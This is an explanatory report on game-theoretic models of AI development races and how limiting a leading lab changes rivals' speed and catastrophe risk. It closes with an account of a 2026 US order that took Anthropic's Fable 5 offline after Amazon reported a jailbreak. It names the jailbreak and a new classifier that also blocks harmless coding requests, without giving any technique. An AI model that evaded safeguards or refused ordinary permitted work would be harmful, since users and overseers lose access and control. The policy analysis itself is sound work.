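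If the same is true of AI companies, taking the leader out of the race would make its rivals try harder. But other economists have disputed the golf result. One reanalysis found no superstar effect after correcting what its authors considered a flaw in the study's design. Another test used the tour's nearly random pairings and found that golfers who played alongside Woods did no worse than others. The pairing test is less damaging, because every golfer in a tournament has to beat Woods to win, including those who aren't paired with him. It is stronger evidence against intimidation than against discouragement. The reanalysis is a more serious problem, and because of it the golf data support the theory only weakly.

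A golfer can also earn good money by finishing second or tenth. How discouraged a trailing AI company would be depends partly on whether the prize is shared in this way or goes almost entirely to the winner.

### Choosing how tightly to restrict a technology

In all the contests so far, effort is costly. In AI development, a company can also get ahead by removing restrictions, and the main downside for the company is the added danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest of this kind. Polborn is also one of the three economists who developed the model of firms that divide a budget between speed and safety.

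Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, for instance how much an AI system may do on its own. A looser technology is more powerful. But there is a threshold, which nobody knows in advance, beyond which it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest developer. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (sum of x^α over all developers)

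Here x is a developer's looseness, and α measures how much a more powerful technology improves the odds of winning. A catastrophe lowers each developer's payoff by 1, winning is worth π, and losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

A developer that is stricter than its loosest competitor gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it will loosen its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all developers are equally loose, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The developer with the highest π determines how loose they all are, because it is the most tempted to loosen further.

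If α is large enough, every developer drops all restrictions, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe. In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. In the safest equilibrium, two developers accept a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and a 42 percent chance when α is 30. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a developer gains nothing from being the only careful one.

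When the prize is no larger than the harm from a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers. With α at 3, it falls to 6.1 percent with three developers and 2.6 percent with ten. One developer among many gains little by loosening its restrictions slightly, but a catastrophe would harm it just as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the opposite, probably because a firm's carelessness in their race matters only if that firm wins, so a firm in a larger field is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's contest, every developer's technology is in use, so the one with the loosest restrictions endangers everyone whether or not it wins.

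Polborn does not study a limit on one developer, but its effects follow from the model's equations. Suppose there are two developers, α is still 3, and a regulator allows the leader only half its previous looseness. The rival can now beat the leader with a less dangerous system, so it also tightens its restrictions, though not as far. The risk of catastrophe falls from 6.7 to 4.9 percent. The rule also removes the equilibrium of complete recklessness, since the rival can no longer assume that the leader would cause the catastrophe anyway.

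With three developers, the same rule raises the risk from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. The leader drops back, leaving the other two in nearly a two-way contest. A rule that made all three tighten their restrictions would avoid this.

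## Slowing one of three equal labs

In Polborn's contest, limiting one of three developers raised the risk of catastrophe because it left the other two in a closer race. Gan's model of three AI labs gives the opposite result. When one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two also slow down and the risk falls, though by much less than if all three followed the same rule. The three labs start out equal, so the restrained lab is not a leader, and applying the result to a cap on a leader requires further analysis.

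### How the labs race

The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has the same amount of compute, which doubles every six months. Each lab chooses a fixed share to put into capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A lab that puts 50 percent into capability research finishes in 18 months.

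Halving the share of its compute that a lab spends on research, from 50 to 25 percent, delays the lab by only about four months. This is because research speed rises only with the square root of the compute used, and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth 1 unit (its *surviving stake*), and one lab also wins commercial leadership, worth 3 units. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival raises its odds of beating that rival by about 8 percent.

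### The racing hurdle

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay makes the race safer by some minimum amount. Gan calls this minimum the *racing hurdle* and measures it in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the takeoff period. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

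In the baseline, the racing hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. This means a lab would delay another month only if the same delay at all three labs cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month | Why it discourages delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | A later payoff is worth slightly less |
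| Hazard externality | 0.5 | A lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds |
| Contest | 7.5 | A later arrival lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize |

The contest part follows from the payoffs. With equal chances, each lab expects its stake of 1 plus a third of the prize, or 2 in total. If it arrives a month before the others, its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent and its expected payoff to 2.05, a gain of 2.5 percent. Since the lab bears only a third of the danger it adds, the reduction in hazard has to be three times as large to make up for losing that gain, which gives 7.5 percent. For N labs, the whole hurdle is

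Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (one half).

A rule that binds all three labs has a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, because some lab wins the prize whatever the common speed and the rule takes the whole danger into account. The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff allows 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. Under that rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best share for capability research is 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

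The 7.5 percent comes from an assumption, not from a measurement of how fiercely AI companies compete. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then made the contest just strong enough to produce that share. Without the contest, labs in the model would put only 0.33 percent into research. But the contest alone doesn't explain the race, because a lab that still competed for the prize but bore all the danger its own research added would choose 3.1 percent.

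### One lab held back

Gan then holds one lab to a low research share and lets its two rivals choose theirs. Without this limit, all three labs choose 50 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab bound | Catastrophe probability, all bound | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
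| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab, which accounts for a third of the hazard at first and almost none once it nearly stops. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their response contributes only 4 of the 18 percentage points in the first row. In the other rows it contributes one or two points.

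The drop in the rivals' research from 50 to 35 percent delays them by only about two months. The restrained lab arrives 51 months later than before, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. It would gain a great deal by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge of this kind would not hold. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not help because it sets no limit on speed.

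In this scenario, a near-total stop by one lab lowers the risk even if both rivals respond by raising their research to 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 68 percent, below the original 75. If the restrained lab were instead held at 10 percent, the same response would cancel nearly all the benefit. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that each lab causes a third of the danger. If the most capable developer causes more than a third, which seems likely, capping it would reduce the risk more.

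The limit restricts the lab's use of compute but lets it keep its chips. It is therefore more like the limit on the leader's speed in the fixed-budget example than like a cap on total compute, and it doesn't make chips cheaper for rivals.

### When rivals speed up

Slowing one lab affects its rivals in two opposing ways. The remaining race is closer, so an extra month changes a rival's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.7. But each rival now has nearly an even chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff from 2 to about 2.5 and gives it more to lose in a catastrophe. In the baseline the second effect is stronger, so the rivals' hurdle falls from 8.3 to roughly 7.5 percent a month.

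Gan finds that when one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the surviving stake, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the only rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs and 8 with four. The baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times the stake, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. Gan assumed the size of the prize, so the model does not show whether real companies would slow down or speed up in response to a mild limit.

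A drastic limit is more likely to slow the rivals. If one of the three labs gives up the prize completely, the same equations imply that the other two slow down whenever the prize is worth more than the stake. With a prize worth twice the stake, rivals would speed up under a mild limit and slow down under a near-total one, much as in the lottery contest.

When one lab leads and the chances of winning are unequal, Gan's equations give the threshold as (1 − 2p)/p², where p is each rival's current chance of winning. This equals 3 when p is one third. If the leader is a year ahead, each rival has a 22 percent chance, and the threshold rises to about 11. A mild cap on this leader would therefore make its rivals speed up unless the prize were worth more than about 11 times the surviving stake.

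A cap that brought the leader back level with its rivals would have a modest effect. A rival's gain from arriving a month earlier would rise from 2.3 to 2.5 percent. The leader's gain would rise from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, so it too would have more reason to hurry wherever the cap left it a choice. The same tendency is much stronger in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The calculation covers only the change in the chances of winning, not any other difference between a leader and a follower.

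### Safety effort and risk compensation

Gan's test shows little about the rivals' safety *effort*, because every lab's safety share stays at 5 percent of its compute. When the rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent, the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 45 to 60 percent. The rivals become safer only because their safety researchers have about two more months to work. Gan had to hold the safety share constant because labs in the model earn nothing from customers and, if free to choose, would move all their customer compute into safety.

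The earlier example of a 25 percent safety share comes from a separate test that imposes higher shares on all three labs. The third column of the next table is calculated from the model's equations with research held at 50 percent, and the other columns are Gan's results.

| Safety share imposed on every lab | Research share the labs choose | Catastrophe probability if research stayed at 50% | Catastrophe probability after the labs respond |
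|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% |

The labs undo about a quarter of the benefit by racing faster. Cheaper safety methods can cause the same risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation give the examples of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, where extra risk-taking usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. They expect the effect to be stronger when companies compete and when much of the harm would fall on others.

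Risk compensation occurs in Gan's model because more safety research leaves less danger ahead, so another month of delay prevents less of it. The improvement from delay then falls below the racing hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, and the labs speed up. At a safety share of 25 percent, they would go even faster if they had any customer compute left to take.

A minimum safety share therefore works better with a limit on research. The customer minimum in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would act as such a limit, since it prevents this response. The proposal would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, because companies might at first use the compute reserved for safety to improve capabilities.

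Labs also race faster when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of work yielded 25 percent more safety knowledge and the labs kept their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise their research share to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

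The labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. When each month yields a quarter less knowledge, delay adds too little safety to be worthwhile. The labs race at 95 percent research, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89 percent. Gan's labs do not borrow from one another, but if a cap shrank the leader's safety research, real rivals that relied on the leader's published methods might become both less safe and faster.

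### The scenario behind the numbers

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent probability and the three companies from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. The project offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. In the same illustration, it supposes that strict regulation of risk would cut the probability to 40 percent. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause, which determines how much a month of delay adds to safety in the model.

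The model's division of compute is also an assumption, though its safety share is not far from the little evidence available. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. That figure excludes work that helps safety and capability equally, which was counted as capability work. It is also a share of research compute, whereas the model's 5 percent is a share of all compute. Gan puts paying customers at no more than 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. If research used the rest, safety would get roughly 4 percent of the total, and capability research would get more than the model's 50 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making such divisions public.

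A lower level of danger weakens the case for a common rule but does not remove it. Gan repeats the main calculations with a catastrophe probability of 25 percent, close to one group of forecasters' estimate for AI takeover by 2100. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, of which the contest supplies only about 1 percent. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. If one lab followed that rule and its rivals did not respond, the probability would fall to between 18 and 19 percent, again just under a third of the reduction the common rule achieves.

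Surveys of AI researchers give still lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent, which the model cannot accommodate. Below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize, so no contest could explain the assumed share of 50 percent. The same problem arises if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, which is well within the range of 9 to 18 months that Gan cites as median forecasts. If the contest keeps its baseline strength in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into research.

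The labs also cannot change their research shares during the race, so a rival can plan for restraint but not react to it as it happens. Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han did react from round to round, although those whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later. The AI Futures Project warns that limiting research to a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable. In Gan's test, too, about nine-tenths of the two-month delay from the rivals' response comes in the first half of the capability range, whereas three-quarters of the danger at full speed lies in the second half. However, the safety knowledge from those early months carries over and reduces the later danger.

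Finally, a lead can change while a limit is in force. A follower can learn from the leader's work, but has less to learn as it catches up. Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a leader that pauses therefore stays ahead longer than the size of its lead would suggest.

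## A leader that pauses while its rival catches up

Unlike the labs in Gan's model, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can change speed at any moment. A leader that slows down therefore has to consider whether its rival, once it catches up, will also slow down or will keep going and take the lead.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, grows at that speed. The safety threshold, X, is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold.

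The risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm. If that firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. If it is a distance D above the threshold, disaster occurs at a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as D grows, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A leader that pauses above the threshold therefore stays dangerous until the threshold rises to the leader's level.

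Before a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where α measures how much its own capability raises its profit and β how much its rival's capability lowers it. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and firms discount later profits at a rate r. They count only their own losses in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. On the other hand, the firms know exactly where the threshold is, which no real AI company does.

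The examples below use the values α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2 from the paper. These values are illustrative, and a unit of time doesn't correspond to any number of months.

### Racing and pacing

A firm that follows the *racing strategy* always chooses speed 1, while one that follows the *pacing strategy* chooses its speed according to its position.

| Position of the firm | Speed |
|---|---|
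| Behind its rival | 1 |
| Level, below the threshold (D < 0) | 1 |
| Level, on the threshold (D = 0) | g |
| Level, slightly above it (0 < D ≤ D̄) | 0 |
| Level, far above it (D > D̄) | 1 |
| Ahead of its rival | The best response to a rival that races to catch up |

D̄ is the distance at which two level firms do equally well by waiting for the threshold or by racing forever. At greater distances they do better by racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

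A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but it then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader moves with it at speed g.

The lagging firm races even under the pacing strategy. Its racing adds no danger, because danger depends only on the more capable firm, and its profit grows as it catches up. If the lagging firm slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to do so.

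### Three regimes

Suppose both firms are level on the threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5, which makes the future worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit. If they race together, profits grow at a rate of 1. With a constant hazard h, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + h). When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value:

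λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β),

where R is the value of racing together from the threshold.

Racing together is worth more than pacing together if the effective hazard is below 0.5. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

The upper cutoff is the hazard h above which a leader whose rival always races does better by staying on the threshold than by racing. On the threshold, the leader's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 and the rival's progress lowers it at the same rate, so its profit is constant and worth 1/3 for as long as it stays ahead. Racing is worth 1/(2 + h), which is less than 1/3 if h is above 1. The cutoff is therefore 1 in this case, and (1 − g)α in general.

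| Effective hazard | Strategies that can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down loses ground to its rival only if the rival does not slow down too. The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress reduces profits more.

Remarks by two heads of AI companies fit the middle range. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis said he thought so, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. It is easy to say this in an interview, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do.

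Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

### One slowdown, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. The leader slows to 0.5, the speed of the threshold, while the rival continues at 1. The gap closes at a rate of 0.5, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have a capability of 0.30. There has been no danger up to this point.

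If both firms follow the pacing strategy, they stay on the threshold after the rival catches up, and the danger never returns. If the rival always races, the leader has to race again, now without its lead.

The table shows each firm's expected profits as a multiple of its own starting profit. Fudenberg and Koh report the leader's payoffs in the first two rows, and the other figures follow from their equations.

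| Course of events | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows until level, then both race | 0.3396 | 0.428 |
| Leader slows until level, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |

A leader that expects its rival to keep racing does better by racing at once, but only by 1.5 percent. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, slowing down raises its payoff by about 7 percent. The rival gains from the slowdown in both cases.

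### If a rule forces the leader to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh do not model a compulsory pause, but their equations suggest what one would do. Suppose a rule holds the leader to the speed of the threshold. For simplicity, assume the hazard jumps to a fixed level when either firm passes the threshold, so that this level is also the effective hazard. The next table shows what the rival can expect once it catches up.

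| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Rival races while the rule still holds the old leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the rival races past the leader whether or not the rule continues. The rule delays the danger for as long as the rival takes to catch up, 0.2 units in the example, and does not change the speed of the race after that.

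At 0.7, the result depends on when the rule ends. If it ends when the rival draws level, the rule does not determine whether the firms pace together or resume the race. If it continues to hold the old leader back, the rival races, because 0.455 is more than 0.400. Here, a firm holds back because the other would chase it, and a leader bound by the rule cannot. A permanent cap on a named leader could therefore end restraint that the two firms would have kept up without it. The danger would be as great as if both raced, since it depends only on the firm in front.

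At 1.2, the rival paces even if the old leader can't respond. The rule is mostly unnecessary here, because a leader on the threshold would have paced anyway. It could still matter for a leader above the threshold. In another of the paper's examples, such a leader races further before it pauses, although the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff.

With a fixed hazard, the rival stops racing past a bound leader when the hazard reaches 1. In the step-by-step example, where the hazard rises with distance, it stops at about 0.9. That rival would get 0.3998 from racing past and 0.4 from pacing, so it is nearly indifferent between the two.

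A rule that applied to whichever firm was in front would avoid this problem, because it would bind the rival as soon as the rival tried to pass. Once the firms were level, it would work like Gan's common rule.

The rule could also end too early if the leader starts above the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.7, the leader is 0.1 above the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, and a regulator stops it completely. The rival draws level after 0.1 units of time, but the threshold takes 0.2 to reach the same level. When the firms draw level, they are still 0.05 above the threshold, which is more than the D̄ of 0.035 at this hazard, so both would race if the rule ended then. The rule would have to bind both firms until the threshold reached their level.

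A permanent stop gives a better result in *Racing to Ruin*, because danger there comes only from developing the technology and ends when the last firm stops. In one example, two equal firms both stop at a technology level of about 3.5, by which point the chance of disaster is 78 percent. If a rule stopped one of them at level 1, the paper's equations imply that the other would stop at about 2.3, with a 54 percent chance of disaster. It would stop sooner because its market share grows as it pulls ahead, leaving less to gain from going further. Stopping both at level 1 would reduce the chance to 22 percent.

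### When rivals cannot see internal models

In the main version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In a second version, each new model stays hidden for a lag, L, before deployment, and it earns no profit and creates no danger until it is deployed.

If a firm breaks a pact by racing while its rival paces, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival sees the first sign and starts racing too. The rival can't close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than 1.

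With a fixed hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.4. Breaking the pact is worth 0.370 if the rival sees new models at once, and close to 0.455 if they stay hidden for a very long time. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.20 units of time, so pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than that. By comparison, a racing firm would need 0.35 units to double its profit if its rival stood still. The longest lag that still allows pacing is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can last however long the lag is, because racing ahead is worth no more than pacing even if the rival never reacts.

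Under a deployment cap that lengthens the lag, the leader could race in private and release a much stronger model when the cap ended. A rival that expected this would have little reason to hold back. An indefinite ban would tempt the leader less, since hidden progress earns nothing until release. A hidden race may also be more dangerous than it is in the theoretical model, because a real company's internal models could cause harm before anyone outside uses them.

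Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies host evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. If the evaluators report internal progress, the lag that matters for restraint shrinks even though companies deploy models no faster.

A leader that has really stopped its research also needs its rival to know. *Racing to Ruin* finds that if news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. But if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster news can make both prefer to wait for the other to stop first. A public order that stopped the leader's research would settle who stops first, whereas a ban on releases would leave the rival unsure whether the research had stopped.

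### Laggards that give up or leapfrog

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, development is free, so the lagging firm never gives up. Older models of patent races include the cost of research, so a laggard may quit. In one model from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on its accumulated experience, and the race is unprofitable if both firms stay in. The firm that starts second could still win by luck but could never become the favourite, and it drops out at once, however short the other's head start.

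A laggard keeps trying if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader. It has that chance if the research has several stages and it may, by luck, complete the first one sooner. It also has a chance if firms learn about each other's progress late, because a firm that is slightly behind can then catch up before the leader reacts.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the second case with a race in which a firm can take zero, one or two steps in each period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind stops trying, and the leader continues at one step per period. Firms that are level each take two steps per period, provided the finish is close enough for the prize to cover the cost. In this race, holding a distant leader back until its rival caught up would replace one firm working slowly with two working at full speed.

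*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) presents a model in which the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers' model in the laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

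None of the patent-race models includes a shared disaster, so they do not cover when firms would choose to pace. But AI development is expensive, so their account of distant rivals is more realistic than one in which every trailing firm is already racing.

### Safety progress that no firm controls

The main limitation of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. The firms choose how fast to develop AI but not how much to invest in making it safe. A firm that paces is more cautious, but the model does not show whether its safety effort or safety share has changed. Gan notes this difference from his own model in his paper on allocating compute, where safety knowledge grows with the compute that a lab gives to safety research.

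A cap could change how fast the threshold moves, especially if much of the field's safety research comes from the leader. Suppose the effective hazard is fixed at 0.55, so that both racing and pacing are possible when the threshold moves at 0.5. If a compute cap reduced the leader's safety research and slowed the threshold to 0.4, the lower cutoff would rise to 0.6 and only racing would be possible. If the leader instead moved compute from capability research to safety and the threshold sped up to 0.8, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.4 and only pacing would be possible.

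## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's best models offline

The theoretical models make different predictions about how rivals respond when the leader is held back. A real case occurred in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to take its two best models offline for 18 days. The order was a deployment cap because it restricted who could use the models but did not limit compute or research.

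### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic said at the launch that the two were the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked for dangerous requests, such as requests for help with hacking, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

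Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not comply. That evening it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

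The letter required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, that he had refused, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company ever refused to fix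 anything, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

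Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but its later tests are at least specific. Amazon's report contained one working demonstration of an attack, and every older model Anthropic tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same one. If those tests are right, the order removed a model that was no more dangerous in this respect than models Anthropic's rivals were still selling.

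Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or remote access to one as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rivals therefore learned on 12 June that the government was willing to use a power that few of them had probably planned for.

### How the ban ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable remained barred. The approved list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next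 day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The ban had become something close to the conditional cap that follows from Jensen's suggestion about safety audits, in which a leader earns a looser limit by passing an audit. A real audit has a published standard, but Anthropic had to learn through negotiation how much would be enough.

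### Whether Anthropic was in the lead

Fable was the leading public model on two indexes. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, gave it 64.9 points on its index of model capability, nearly 5 more than any other company's best model. On Epoch AI's index, Fable led GPT-5.5 Pro by only one point, 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani.

Neither index covers unreleased models. OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the order, and in July that model scored one point below Fable. Anthropic's lead in June was probably narrower than it looked from outside, unless Anthropic also had a stronger unreleased model.

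Whether the ban put a rival in front depends on the index. Anthropic had held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index, and its second model, Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro became the best model that anyone could buy. On both indexes, the gap between Anthropic's best model on sale and its closest rival's shrank to almost nothing. A tie is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but the gap in that race is the difference in how fast each team can build the *next* system, which the order hardly affected.

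### What the order left alone

Anthropic could keep training models, and under the terms of the letter its American staff could still use Fable and Mythos. Foreign staff could not use Mythos for two weeks. Axios reports that many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. Losing access may have slowed some research, but the effect can't have been large. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July.

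The ban also freed some compute. At launch, Anthropic had said it would remove Fable from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity, so the chips that served Fable were scarce. Those chips could have gone to customers of other models, to capability research or to safety research, but no source reports which.

### Anthropic's safety work

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

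Anthropic said the jailbreak had only allowed routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. If so, the new classifier made Fable slightly harder to use and very little safer. The government presumably disagreed, since it otherwise had no reason to wait for the fix.

The commitments on future models may matter more. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before a broad release. It also promised dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research, and a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale accounts for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds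 of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover it.

Together these steps suggest that the leader's safety effort rose, at least in the area that had worried the government. Anthropic did not publish how many staff or how much compute they took. It did report doubling the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before the launch, but the order cannot have caused that because it came later. The extra people came from other Anthropic teams, and if some of them had worked on other kinds of safety, the company's total safety effort rose by less than the doubling suggests.

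Nearly all of this work also concerns misuse by hackers. The order gave Anthropic no particular reason to spend more on the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which is the danger in several of the race models.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, changed its plans within two weeks of the order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies. It had expected to release the model in stages, but not under limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company accepted the limits at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

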